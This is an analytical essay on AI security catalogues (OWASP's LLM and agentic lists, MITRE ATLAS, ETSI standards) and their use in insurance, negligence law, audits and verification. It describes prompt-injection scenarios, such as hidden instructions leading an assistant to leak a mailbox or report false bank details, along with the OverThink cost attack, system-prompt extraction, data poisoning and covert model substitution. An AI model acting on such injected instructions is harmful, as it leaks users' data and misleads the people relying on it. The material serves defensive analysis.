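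Classifying an incident as prompt injection (LLM01 in OWASP, AML.T0051 in ATLAS) does not determine whether insurance covers it. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System". If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a mailbox, the insurer could argue that no unauthorised access took place, because the assistant had permission to read the mail and the attacker never logged in. The customer could argue that the attacker gained access through the assistant. Leung and colleagues still expect most injection claims to go to cyber insurers, with AI policies covering some of the rest.

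They also write that insurers use the OWASP and MITRE lists as evidence when deciding whom to insure and at what price. They name AIUC, Armilla and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, but saw no internal pricing rules, so it is unclear whether a finding under LLM01 changes anyone's premium. The insurers' marketing suggests that they use a different vocabulary. The study sorts their specialities into hallucination, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), bias, copyright and similar claims, agent failure and deepfakes. Most of these categories describe losses, while ATLAS describes attacks.

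For one kind of risk, the study recommends changing the agent's design before turning to insurance. An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of features the "lethal trifecta". None of the 26 products expressly covers or excludes it. An underwriter could learn more by asking whether an agent has all three features than by asking whether its owner has "addressed" LLM01.

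Insurance cover also seems only weakly related to how often problems occur. Leung and colleagues cite their own follow-up study of 3,054 public incidents, which found no cases of model drift, although seven products expressly cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, and three products cover it. Drift happens slowly and rarely makes the news, so the study probably undercounts it.

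Claims data would be better evidence, but AIUC and Armilla had been selling AI cover for less than two years and had published none. Even if 2% of uncertified agents and only 1% of certified ones led to a claim each year, researchers would need to observe about 2,300 policies of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for careful companies being more likely to seek certification.

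### Reasonable care in negligence claims

If an agent leaks someone's data and no contract covers the loss, the victim may sue for negligence. The court must then decide whether the company took reasonable care. As in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Guess, a widely read list can help show that the risk was foreseeable. It can also show that precautions were available.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

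B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that restricting an assistant to approved image addresses costs $5,000, and that without the restriction there is a 2% chance of a leak costing $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so leaving out the restriction looks careless. An OWASP entry can suggest the precaution and show that the danger is real, but it supplies none of the three numbers.

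Following the list would not be a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but the court said that an entire industry may lag behind what care requires. The 2026 LLM list could even count against a company that relied on a filter, since its guidance for developers is to assume that an attacker will get past the model's defences.

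Officials have already given this kind of weight to another private list. In 2016 California's attorney general wrote that failing to implement all the applicable controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, amounts to a lack of reasonable security. An Ohio law of 2018 gives companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks, including the Center's controls, SP 800-53 and the ISO 27000 standards. When a publisher revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Ohio's law does not name the OWASP lists or ATLAS.

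A court can also find an AI system's owner careless without relying on a catalogue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. OWASP would classify the error as misinformation, but the tribunal did not need that classification to reach its decision.

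None of these rulings or laws tests the LLM list or ATLAS, so a lawyer who relied on either would have to argue by analogy. The victim would also have to prove causation. If the injection would have got through even with every filter that OWASP recommends, the missing filters did not cause the loss. Causation would be easier to prove in a claim based on excessive permissions, because an assistant without access to the mailbox could not have leaked its contents.

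## What the catalogues leave out

Audits, contracts and scans based on the catalogues leave out whatever the catalogues leave out. Some omissions are deliberate, and the publishers are fairly open about them. Others come from delay or from assumptions about who the attacker is.

### Limits the publishers admit

OWASP describes its 2026 top ten as a guide to "the most critical security risks" facing applications built on language models. Because the list is limited to ten entries, it can omit other serious risks. The first edition left out 33 threats that its working group had written up.

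The 2026 list probably leaves out at least one risk that turned up often in the incident records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, so at least ten other risks must have had more incidents. The published list includes only nine others, so unless OWASP counted incidents in finer categories than the final ten, a risk with more recorded incidents than prompt injection has no entry. The records are a biased sample, so that risk may not deserve an entry, but readers would benefit from seeing it named.

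OWASP also divides AI risks between two lists. The LLM list covers models as components of an application, and the agentic list covers them as actors that make plans and use tools. Chang and colleagues describe the agentic list as covering risks from autonomous decisions, delegation and tool use, such as an attacker hijacking an agent's goal.

The LLM and agentic lists overlap, since the LLM list includes excessive agency. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports project co-lead Steve Wilson's argument that the hardest problems are now outside the model. A customer-service chatbot can become an agent in an afternoon if someone gives it a tool for issuing refunds. Its developers then need the agentic list as well, but their risk register may still refer only to the LLM list.

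ATLAS has a different limit, because even its lowest maturity label requires a technique to have worked in research. This keeps out speculation, but defenders cannot use ATLAS to prepare for an attack nobody has tried. Cunningham and Dotter call it "the definitive knowledge base", but they announce so many recent additions in the same post that it must have been missing a lot shortly before.

### What outside reviewers found

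In their report on Cisco's rival framework, Chang and colleagues rated ATLAS and the OWASP lists on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | ATLAS | OWASP lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Yes | Yes |
| Stages of an AI system's life | Partial | Partial |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial |
| Several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound | No | No |
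| Harmful content | No | No |
| One scheme that unites all of these | No | No |

They write that OWASP's scope is intentionally narrow, that its list gives little detail on how attacks unfold, and that it is "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective". They call ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind, but criticise its reliance on documented attacks and note that it does not prescribe controls.

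Chang and colleagues give no rule for choosing between "yes", "partial" and "no", and some of the ratings look too harsh. They rate OWASP "no" on harmful content but describe its coverage as "limited" in the text, and the LLM list has an entry on misinformation. The "no" for ATLAS on agents was correct only briefly, if at all, since Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has expanded its coverage of them. ATLAS also listed 32 mitigations a month before Cisco's report, although it doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

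The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff from Google, Amazon and IBM, reviewed OWASP more favourably. In an earlier draft of its review, CoSAI described each framework, identified which staff would use it and noted what was missing. Several problems recurred, including too little detail on how to respond to an incident and no good way to tell when a model's behaviour has drifted.

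The final version of CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) concludes that OWASP's LLM list succeeds because it puts "actionable guidance over comprehensive coverage", but that its focus on language models misses wider problems. According to the paper, defenders can learn from ATLAS how attacks work but struggle to turn that knowledge into protection.

Cisco and CoSAI seem to disagree about whether OWASP's advice is practical, but they may have different tasks in mind. A developer can read the entry on excessive agency and remove an assistant's unnecessary tools the same day. Someone who has to write a company-wide set of controls needs more detail than the entry provides.

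The two assessments are not fully independent, because a Cisco employee co-led CoSAI's review. The other lead works for Trend Micro, which sponsors OWASP's project. CoSAI also overstates the evidence behind both catalogues. It credits ATLAS with more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", although some ATLAS techniques have worked only in research. It also describes the LLM list as distilled from thousands of vulnerability reports, but it did so a year before OWASP first used incident records in the ranking.

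*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a study for the Japan AI Safety Institute, compared ATLAS with its own list of eleven attack types and found no match for several attacks. These included Rowhammer, in which an attacker changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, and property inference, which reveals general facts about a model's training data, such as the proportion of men and women in it. MITRE has added many techniques since, so some of these gaps may have closed. Unlike Cisco, the study includes attacks that combine several kinds of data among the concerns OWASP identifies.

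*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic comparison. It reviews 120 studies of language models that companies sell as online services, defines six security goals for such services, and maps the catalogues to those goals entry by entry. A catalogue covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and partly covers the goal if it addresses it only through general governance or a neighbouring category.

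| Goal | What it means | OWASP LLM list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Nobody steals the model or its hidden instructions | Covered | Covered |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, replies and training data stay private | Covered | Covered |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's policy and the developer's instructions | Covered | Covered |
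| Service integrity | Customers get the model and the bill they agreed to | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Availability and cost | The service keeps running at a bounded cost | Covered | Covered |
| Accountability | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour | Missed | Missed |

Both catalogues got the same rating on every goal. By this measure, a company that already uses one of them would get more detail by adding the other, but would not cover any more goals.

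The ratings are limited to OWASP's 2025 edition and probably an old version of ATLAS. Zhou, Luo and colleagues call technique AML.T0056 "LLM Meta Prompt Extraction", but Kiribuchi and colleagues had already listed it as "Extract LLM System Prompt" in 2025.

The scoring rule is also generous. A catalogue with an entry on leaked data could count as covering user confidentiality even if it omitted timing attacks, in which a customer guesses another customer's prompt from how quickly a shared cache responds. Service integrity is a harder test, partly by design. Zhou, Luo and colleagues defined that goal because they thought existing taxonomies lacked it, so they were likely to find a gap there.

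### Missing attacks, systems and harms

An attack missing from a catalogue needs a new entry. A system outside the catalogue's scope needs a different catalogue, and some harms may not belong in any security catalogue.

Covert model substitution is an example of a missing attack. A customer pays for one model, and the provider or a reseller quietly supplies a cheaper one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues define an honest service by two conditions that must hold for every request x:

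D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x)).

Here M* is the model in the contract and S is the service that actually answers. D measures how much their likely outputs differ, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences. In the second condition, c is the bill, π is the published price and τ is the number of tokens the service used. Substituting another model breaks the first condition, and overcounting tokens breaks the second.

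An audit from mid-2024 tested nine providers of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the outputs differed statistically from those of the original model. A provider may have compressed the model just to save memory, so the differences don't establish fraud, but they can invalidate a company's security tests. The company might spend weeks attacking one model, and its users might then be served by another that is easier to fool.

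Overcounting is hard to detect because reasoning models produce tokens that customers pay for but never see. Suppose a reply has 500 visible tokens and 5,000 hidden ones. A provider that overstates the hidden count by 20% adds 1,000 tokens, which raises the bill by about 18%.

None of the ten entries in OWASP's 2026 list covers dishonest providers. Supply chain risks come closest, but SC Media describes that entry in terms of attackers who tamper with or replace a component, whereas a dishonest provider makes the swap itself. The recent additions to ATLAS that Cunningham and Dotter describe concern attacks on agents and language models. Both catalogues therefore probably still omit dishonest providers.

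OWASP's LLM list does not cover hospital software that looks for tumours in scans and contains no language model. An attacker could make this software miss a tumour by changing a few pixels, which ATLAS covers under evasion. OWASP's agentic list doesn't apply either, because the software isn't an agent. OWASP's AI Exchange does cover such systems, and OWASP has a separate draft top ten for machine learning. A hospital that asks its supplier about "the OWASP Top 10 for AI" may easily get answers based on the wrong document.

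Harms outside security can happen without an attacker. Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of harmful content, including self-harm and unauthorised medical advice. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, nobody has attacked the system or stolen data. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it has no natural place for this case. OWASP's misinformation entry doesn't fit well either, because encouragement can be dangerous without containing a false statement.

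Cisco combines security and harmful content in one framework because attackers can use prompt injection to make a model produce such content. That is a good reason to test for both together, but a weaker one for putting both in the same catalogue, since preventing self-harm requires clinical knowledge that most security teams lack. CoSAI deliberately excludes hallucinations, bias and harmful content from its work. A security catalogue can reasonably do the same, as long as its users don't tell the public that a secure chatbot is therefore safe.

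### How long a new attack takes to appear

OverThink, an attack published in February 2025, makes reasoning models do unnecessary computation. The attacker hides a difficult puzzle in a web page that an application will retrieve. The model works on the puzzle as well as the user's question, then gives its usual answer. The paper reports slowdowns of up to 46 times on one set of questions.

If costs rise in the same proportion, a two-cent request would cost 92 cents. An application that handles 10,000 such requests a day would cost $9,200 a day instead of $200. Users would still get correct answers, so the operator might not notice the problem until the bill arrives.

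| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | OWASP's 2025 edition includes unbounded consumption as a general risk |
| February 2025 | Researchers publish OverThink |
| June 2025 | ATLAS already has a general technique for running up costs, "Cost Harvesting" |
| August 2026 | OWASP's 2026 edition discusses the cost of reasoning models |

ATLAS therefore covered the general category without delay. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched attacks on energy use and speed to Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) within months of OverThink's publication. But such a broad entry does little to warn defenders that a web page can multiply their bill without changing the answers.

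OWASP took about 18 months to add its point about reasoning models. According to Invicti, OWASP now warns in the entry that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and recommends spending caps and token limits. Developers who relied only on request limits in the meantime would have had little protection against OverThink, since each request looks normal. Old advice can also remain in documents that borrow from OWASP, such as the Australian manual, which includes a control on the rate of queries.

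Part of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) dates the previous edition to November 17, 2024, 624 days before the current one. If new attacks appear at a steady rate and editors include each one in the next edition, the average wait is half the interval, or about ten months. With MITRE's monthly releases, the average wait would be about two weeks. Real delays are longer because editors need time to notice and check each attack.

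Faster releases don't get an attack into a catalogue if the editors consider it out of scope. More than two years after the Llama audit, model substitution apparently still had no entry in either catalogue.

### Why a short list can be better

OWASP's supporters have a strong reply to all this: people read short lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues over 1,000 AI risks, and CoSAI praises its comprehensive risk assessment but finds that it offers defenders little practical help. At ten minutes per risk, reading 1,000 risks would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, while reading ten would take less than two hours.

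Let a be the share of teams that act on a list, and r the share of their avoidable losses that it covers. The list then prevents roughly

a × r

of those losses, if the teams that act are typical and their measures work. Suppose half of all teams act on a top ten that covers 70% of avoidable losses. It prevents 35%. A complete list would do better only if more than 35% of teams acted on it, which seems unlikely for a document that takes a month to read.

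This argument depends on r, which varies between systems. Ten well-chosen risks may cover most of what can go wrong with an ordinary chatbot, but the LLM list covers very little of what can go wrong with the hospital's scan reader, regardless of how many people download it.

The list also takes longer to read than it used to. At two minutes a page, the 122 pages of the 2026 edition take about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for the previous one. Many developers will probably read only the ten names and a vendor's summary, and miss additions such as the warning about reasoning costs.

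### When the gaps do damage

An incomplete list does harm mainly when people treat it as the limit of the work rather than a starting point. A contract that requires a supplier to address ten risks gives the supplier no reason to pay for work on an eleventh, and a test plan built from the list can give testers no reason to look beyond it.

The people who most need the list are the most likely to treat it as complete. An experienced security engineer knows that a dishonest provider or a manipulated scan can cause trouble, and will add these risks to the plan. A small company without such an engineer may adopt the Top 10 because it has no other way to decide what matters, and may then assume its work is finished once it has completed all ten rows.

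CoSAI's draft recommends combining several frameworks, but this helps only if they have different gaps. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues' comparison, OWASP and ATLAS do not cover accountability even together. A company could map every entry in both catalogues and still be unable to tell which model answered its customers.

A better safeguard is to add a few blank rows to the risk register and make a named person responsible for filling them. That person should know what the system does and who would be harmed if it failed, and should not start by reading the list. OWASP could help by publishing the risks that narrowly missed the top ten, with a sentence on why each was left out.

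## Why following the catalogues is hard to verify

A company that has identified every risk that matters for its AI assistant, including those missing from the catalogues, must still show that it has dealt with them. An assessor can verify some of the measures OWASP and MITRE recommend in an afternoon, but no test can show that others, including most of those meant to stop prompt injection itself, will keep working.

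### What makes a control verifiable

A control is verifiable if it has a stated requirement and a test whose result two competent assessors would agree on. For example, an assessor can verify that "only the finance team can open the payroll folder" by reading the folder's access list and trying to open it from another account. A second assessor who repeats these steps will get the same answer. "The assistant resists manipulation" isn't verifiable in this way, because one assessor might try ten attacks and another ten thousand.

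Assessors who pass almost everybody will also agree most of the time, without having checked much. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the assessors agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two assessors each pass 90% of systems at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A certifier could have pairs of auditors assess the same sample of AI agents separately and publish the result.

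### OWASP's warnings about its web list

OWASP acknowledges this problem in its older list for web applications. Its advice on the 2021 edition explains that the list documents risks, which are "not necessarily easily testable issues". For example, OWASP considers insecure design, the fourth entry, beyond the scope of most forms of testing. A scanner can find a form field that accepts database commands, but it won't detect that letting a shop's customers reset a password by naming their first pet is insecure.

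Logging is the other example. A program that reads source code can detect missing logging but may be unable to tell whether the application records the events that matter. Penetration testers may set off an alarm in a test environment, but staff rarely watch that environment as closely as the live system. That leaves only interviews and a sample of past incident responses as ways to check.

OWASP says no tool can comprehensively detect, test for or protect against all ten web risks, and calls claims of full coverage "simply untrue". It tells tool vendors to instead use ASVS, its verification standard for web applications.

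Much of this also applies to the AI lists, though unevenly. Data poisoning is even harder to test for than insecure design, because a well-hidden backdoor passes routine tests. Testing for poisoning or supply chain risks also requires access to the training data and build process, which chatting with the finished assistant doesn't provide. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells red-teaming software, recommends reporting such entries as untested rather than counting them as passed.

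Excessive agency is a design mistake, like insecure design on OWASP's web list, but it is easier to check for because an agent's tools and permissions are settings that an assessor can read.

Some vendors are careful about what they claim. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, maps its product to the 2026 entries and describes the mapping as "mine to defend, not OWASP's". LatticeFlow AI has turned OWASP's agentic list into 41 controls and uses its own tests to decide whether an agent passes or fails.

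### Which measures an assessor can check

The next table sorts the main measures against prompt injection by how an assessor can check them. The OWASP measures come from its 2025 entry on prompt injection and from Citadelo's account of the 2026 edition, including its advice on excessive agency. The ATLAS measures come from its mitigations for language models and agents.

| Checked by | Measure | Source | Test | What stays unknown |
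|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Limit tools and permissions | Both | Compare the settings with a written list, then attempt a forbidden action | Whether the list is right; harm from allowed actions |
| Inspection | Run tools with the user's own access rights | Both | Ask for a file that this user may not open | Harm within the user's own access |
| Inspection | Require approval for high-risk actions | Both | Start a payment and see whether it waits | Whether people read what they approve |
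| Inspection | Check the output format with ordinary code | OWASP | Feed the code a malformed reply | Harmful content in the correct format |
| Inspection | Log the system's activity | ATLAS | Perform an action and find it in the log | Whether anyone would recognise an attack |
| Attack | Give the model instructions about its role and limits | Both | Compare attack success rates with and without them | Success of attacks worded differently |
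| Attack | Filter input and output | Both | Send injections and harmless messages, and count the errors | Success of attacks designed to pass the filter |
| Attack | Label untrusted content | OWASP | Place the same injection in labelled and unlabelled text | Whether the model will respect the label next time |
| Attack | Train the model to resist attacks | ATLAS | Run the same attacks on both versions of the model | Success of new attacks, and the effect of later training |

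The measures that an assessor can inspect share one feature, which is that something outside the model enforces or records them. Let A be the set of actions that the surrounding software will carry out, and h(a) the harm that action a can do. Then for any text x that reaches the model,

harm(x) ≤ max h(a), taken over all a in A.

An assessor can examine which actions an agent is permitted to take without guessing what attackers will write. If none of those actions can open the payroll folder, no injection can make the agent open it unless the software enforcing the permissions has a bug. Filters and training only change how likely an injection is to work, which depends on what the attacker writes.

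Harmless actions can combine into a harmful one, so A has to include sequences. An agent may have good reasons to read a private file and to load an image from the web, but by doing both it can leak the file. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, reports that the 2026 edition recommends checking before deployment for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Each is a yes-or-no check, but two assessors could disagree on the answer, for example if only one of them trusts a company wiki that any employee can edit, so the company has to define the terms before the assessment starts.

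Least privilege has the same difficulty. Citadelo gives the clear example of a tool that summarises email, which needs permission to read messages but not to send them. For an assistant that helps with correspondence, one assessor may think it needs to send replies and another that drafting them is enough. If someone specifies "the minimum necessary" as "read and draft, never send", an assessor can check it by trying to make the assistant send a message.

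According to Respan, OWASP also recommends routing privileged actions through a deterministic policy engine, which is ordinary software that always returns the same result for the same request. The engine is supposed to recheck the details of the action and the intent behind it. It can easily check that a payment goes to an approved account. Checking that the user wanted to pay is much harder, and if another language model makes that judgement, an assessor can only estimate its reliability by attacking it.

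An assessor can verify by inspection that a filter is switched on, and audits often accept this as evidence. Two assessors would agree on that finding, but it does not show how many attacks the filter stops. Similarly, OWASP advises running regular attack simulations, and an auditor can easily confirm that these took place, whatever the results.

### Why attack tests have no stable pass mark

A system could meet a set limit in testing, such as an attack success rate of at most 1%, and still be breached, because the rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. If each attempt costs ten cents, a tester with $500 to spend can make 5,000 attempts, while an attacker who hopes to steal data worth $10,000 can make 100,000 before the cost exceeds the possible gain.

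Test results depend on the tester's skill as well as money, since adaptive attacks have beaten published defences that withstood fixed prompts. Respan, whose own software produces a "resistance rate", notes that the figure covers one run with one scope and one budget.

The result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A model update, a change to the developer's instructions or a new tool can raise or lower the success rate. ETSI advises developers to treat major updates as new versions and test them again, but does not define "major". A supplier that replaces its model every two months and tests once a year would spend most of the year relying on results for a model it no longer uses.

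In January, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a specification that addresses this second problem. It replaces occasional audits with automated, ongoing assessment and turns broad legal requirements into measurable quantities. Ongoing assessment would catch a model update that made injections easier, but somebody would still have to choose which attacks to run and how many successes to tolerate.

A regulator could pick one test, as governments do for car crashes, where every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. For example, a system might pass if no more than 1% of 2,000 specified prompt injections succeed, as judged by a specified program. Two assessors would agree on the result if they ran the test often enough to average out the model's randomness. But developers could train their models on those 2,000 injections, and real attackers would use others. If the regulator kept the injections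 secret and regularly replaced them, the test would stay informative for longer, but scores from different years would be hard to compare.

I think a fixed test like this would still be worth having as a minimum, because a system that fails against well-known injections is not ready. But buyers might mistake a pass for evidence of protection against attackers who had seen the test.

### Containing a model that attackers can fool

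In the 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti, the leaders of OWASP's LLM project therefore advise developers to give up on "a model that cannot be fooled". Developers should instead design the surrounding software so that an attacker who fools the model still cannot break anything important. According to Citadelo, filters still have a place, but a lower priority.

The advice lets assessors check more of the list. The clearest case is hidden context exposure, which covers instructions and settings that users aren't supposed to see. If a company relies on the model to keep them secret, an assessor has to try to extract them and can never be sure that a better attempt would fail. OWASP now tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material, so an assessor can read it and look for passwords, access keys and anything else that would help an attacker. A second assessor reading the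 same material would find the same passwords.

Protection against unbounded consumption becomes easier to verify in a similar way. Nobody can list all the requests that might lead to a huge bill for a reasoning model, but an assessor can set a $50 spending cap on a test account and confirm that the service stops there. For prompt injection, the assessor checks what an attack could reach instead of whether it will succeed.

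Containment is much less effective against misinformation. Citadelo reports that OWASP recommends separating the step that generates a claim from the step that acts on it, with a check in between. An assessor can confirm that the check exists, but has to estimate how many false claims it catches. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* adds that a checker from the same model family as the model that wrote the claim may miss the same errors. (Mend.io sells independent checking of AI-written code.) Tight permissions limit the damage a poisoned model can do, but they don't help anyone detect the poisoning.

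Containment also depends on knowing which AI components a company has. Mend.io argues that very few large companies have a reliable record of which AI components can act on their systems, what those components can reach, and who set them up. An assessor might find that all twelve agents in a company's register have the right permissions and never learn about a thirteenth that the marketing team connected to the customer database.

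Even with a complete inventory, an agent can still do harm within its permissions. For example, an assistant might be allowed only to read email and write summaries for its user. A hidden instruction in one message could make it report that a supplier has changed its bank account. An employee who trusts the summary would then send the money to a thief, even though the assistant has broken no rule. The company has to decide in advance whether this counts as something "important" breaking, and the remedy is probably a rule that staff confirm new bank details by phone.

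### What tight limits cost

The main objection to containment is that it can make an agent useless. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools, such as those that run arbitrary commands or fetch any web address. But a coding agent needs to run commands to test its code, and a research assistant needs to fetch web pages. Larry Maccherone objected to the high rank of excessive agency on similar grounds.

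Human approval also takes time. If an agent performs 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, a reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading the requests within a week. If only ten of those actions are hard to undo, and the agent asks only about those, approvals take five minutes a day.

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich measured how much a strict security design called CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the security policy forbids. With these guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

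A loss of seven percentage points is a minor drawback for an agent that handles money. The result doesn't show that the loss would be as small for coding or research agents, because the tasks were fairly short and much real work is more open-ended. For those agents, a company can often restrict where a tool runs instead of removing it. A coding agent can have a full command line on an isolated machine that contains no customer data or production passwords. An assessor can check that isolation without knowing which commands the agent will run.

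### OWASP's attempts at testable requirements

Several OWASP projects try to supply what the top ten lists lack. The most developed is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which has reached version 1.0. Its 191 requirements are organized into twelve chapters and three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for high-value targets such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production.

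One requirement, v1.0-C9.4.3, is to "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent's credentials are the keys or passwords it uses to identify itself to other software, and rotating them means replacing them so that a stolen one stops working. The assessor compares the schedule with the dates the credentials were issued, so two assessors would almost certainly agree on the result.

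OWASP's requirement to rotate credentials doesn't say how often, so a company that replaces them every ten years would satisfy its wording. OWASP could fix this by naming a maximum interval, though the right interval for a bank may be unreasonable for a small internal tool. Precise requirements are easier to check, but also easier to satisfy with a measure that does little.

AISVS comes with a research wiki that describes which attacks each requirement counters, how to audit it and what evidence to collect. The wiki also rates how mature the available tools are and notes open research questions, so an assessor can see where a test is weak. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard calls the standard practical and testable. He is a security consultant at LRQA, an assurance company that has a financial interest in testable standards because clients can pay it to check their compliance.

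The AISVS chapters on input validation and adversarial robustness still have the same problem as other guidance on these topics. An assessor can confirm that a company screens inputs and tests its model with attacks, but any judgment of how well the model resists those attacks depends on how much effort went into the tests.

The AI Testing Guide, now in its first version, is about how to test AI systems. According to Respan, it contains test procedures, threat modelling and checklists, and covers reliability, fairness and privacy as well as security. Two testers who follow the same procedure are more likely to get comparable results, but they could still disagree about what to test, because the guide doesn't specify which of the ten LLM risks apply to a particular application.

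OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of known flaws, which helps a company decide which to repair first. A score cannot show that a control works, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can score it. Scoring also involves judgement, and experts often disagree when they rate the same ordinary software flaw on CVSS, the industry's older scale. According to Invicti, the 2026 LLM list has a new appendix with mappings to nine frameworks, including the AI scoring system. The appendix states which version of each framework it uses, so readers can at least check the mappings against the right text.

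The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is the closest match for the containment advice. It defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks", which are points where other software can inspect an agent's next step and stop it. A company could write a rule once, such as that no agent may pay more than $500 without approval, and apply it on several platforms. An assessor could read the rule and test it by trying to make an agent pay $501 without approval.

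This works only where a platform offers the hooks. Zenity's product can block actions on some platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but on others, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, it can only detect problems and review settings. A rule that one platform enforces may therefore only trigger an alert on another. The OWASP GenAI Security Project did not name any platform that had adopted the standard when it announced it, so the standard's effect on real agents is still unknown.

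The more testable documents also seem to attract less attention. The 2026 LLM list passed 10,000 downloads in two days, while AISVS has 437 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Downloads and stars measure different things, but the gap fits the earlier history of the web list and ASVS.

### Whether ETSI's provisions are easier to test

Formal standards are not always easier to verify, even though companies claim conformity with them. ETSI's EN 304 223, the European Standard on AI security, numbers each provision and uses "shall" for its requirements. Some of them are as easy to check as anything in AISVS, but others are no clearer than an awareness document.

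| Provision | Requirement | Possible test | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes for shared model components | Recalculate each hash and compare | Yes |
| 5.1.2-6 | Grant the AI system only the permissions its function requires, and assess their risk | Compare permissions with documented functions; read the risk assessment | Mostly, if the functions are specific |
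| 5.1.2-2 | Design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Attack it, with methods and effort left open | Probably not |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Every assessor who runs the calculation correctly gets the same code, so checking this provision needs no judgement.

The provision on permissions is nearly as easy to check. If a company documents that its assistant answers questions about deliveries, an assessor can see that it doesn't need access to payroll. But if the document says that the assistant "supports business operations", almost any permission looks necessary. The company writes the description itself, so it can make the requirement easier to meet by being vague.

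The provision on attacks has the most serious problem, because it sets no number of attempts and no acceptable failure rate. Read literally, it may be impossible to meet, since no known defence stops every prompt injection. Elsewhere in the standard, ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after companies apply controls. It also lets operators weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. One assessor could therefore accept a 5% attack success rate because the company had documented that tolerance, while another could fail the same system because some attacks succeeded.

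ETSI left this problem to a separate conformance document, TS 104 216, which is meant to explain how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, but WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the conformance document was still in development. Companies could therefore claim to follow the standard before they had its official guidance on testing. To make "withstand" verifiable, the document would need to specify a set of attacks, a number of attempts, a way of judging the replies and a limit on successes. As with any fixed test, ETSI would then have to choose between published attacks that developers can train against and secret ones that change from year to year.

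A contract that says "conforms to EN 304 223" gives a buyer little more certainty about prompt injection than one that says "addresses LLM01". A clause that lists the agent's permitted actions and lets the buyer try to make the agent go beyond them would be easier to check than either.
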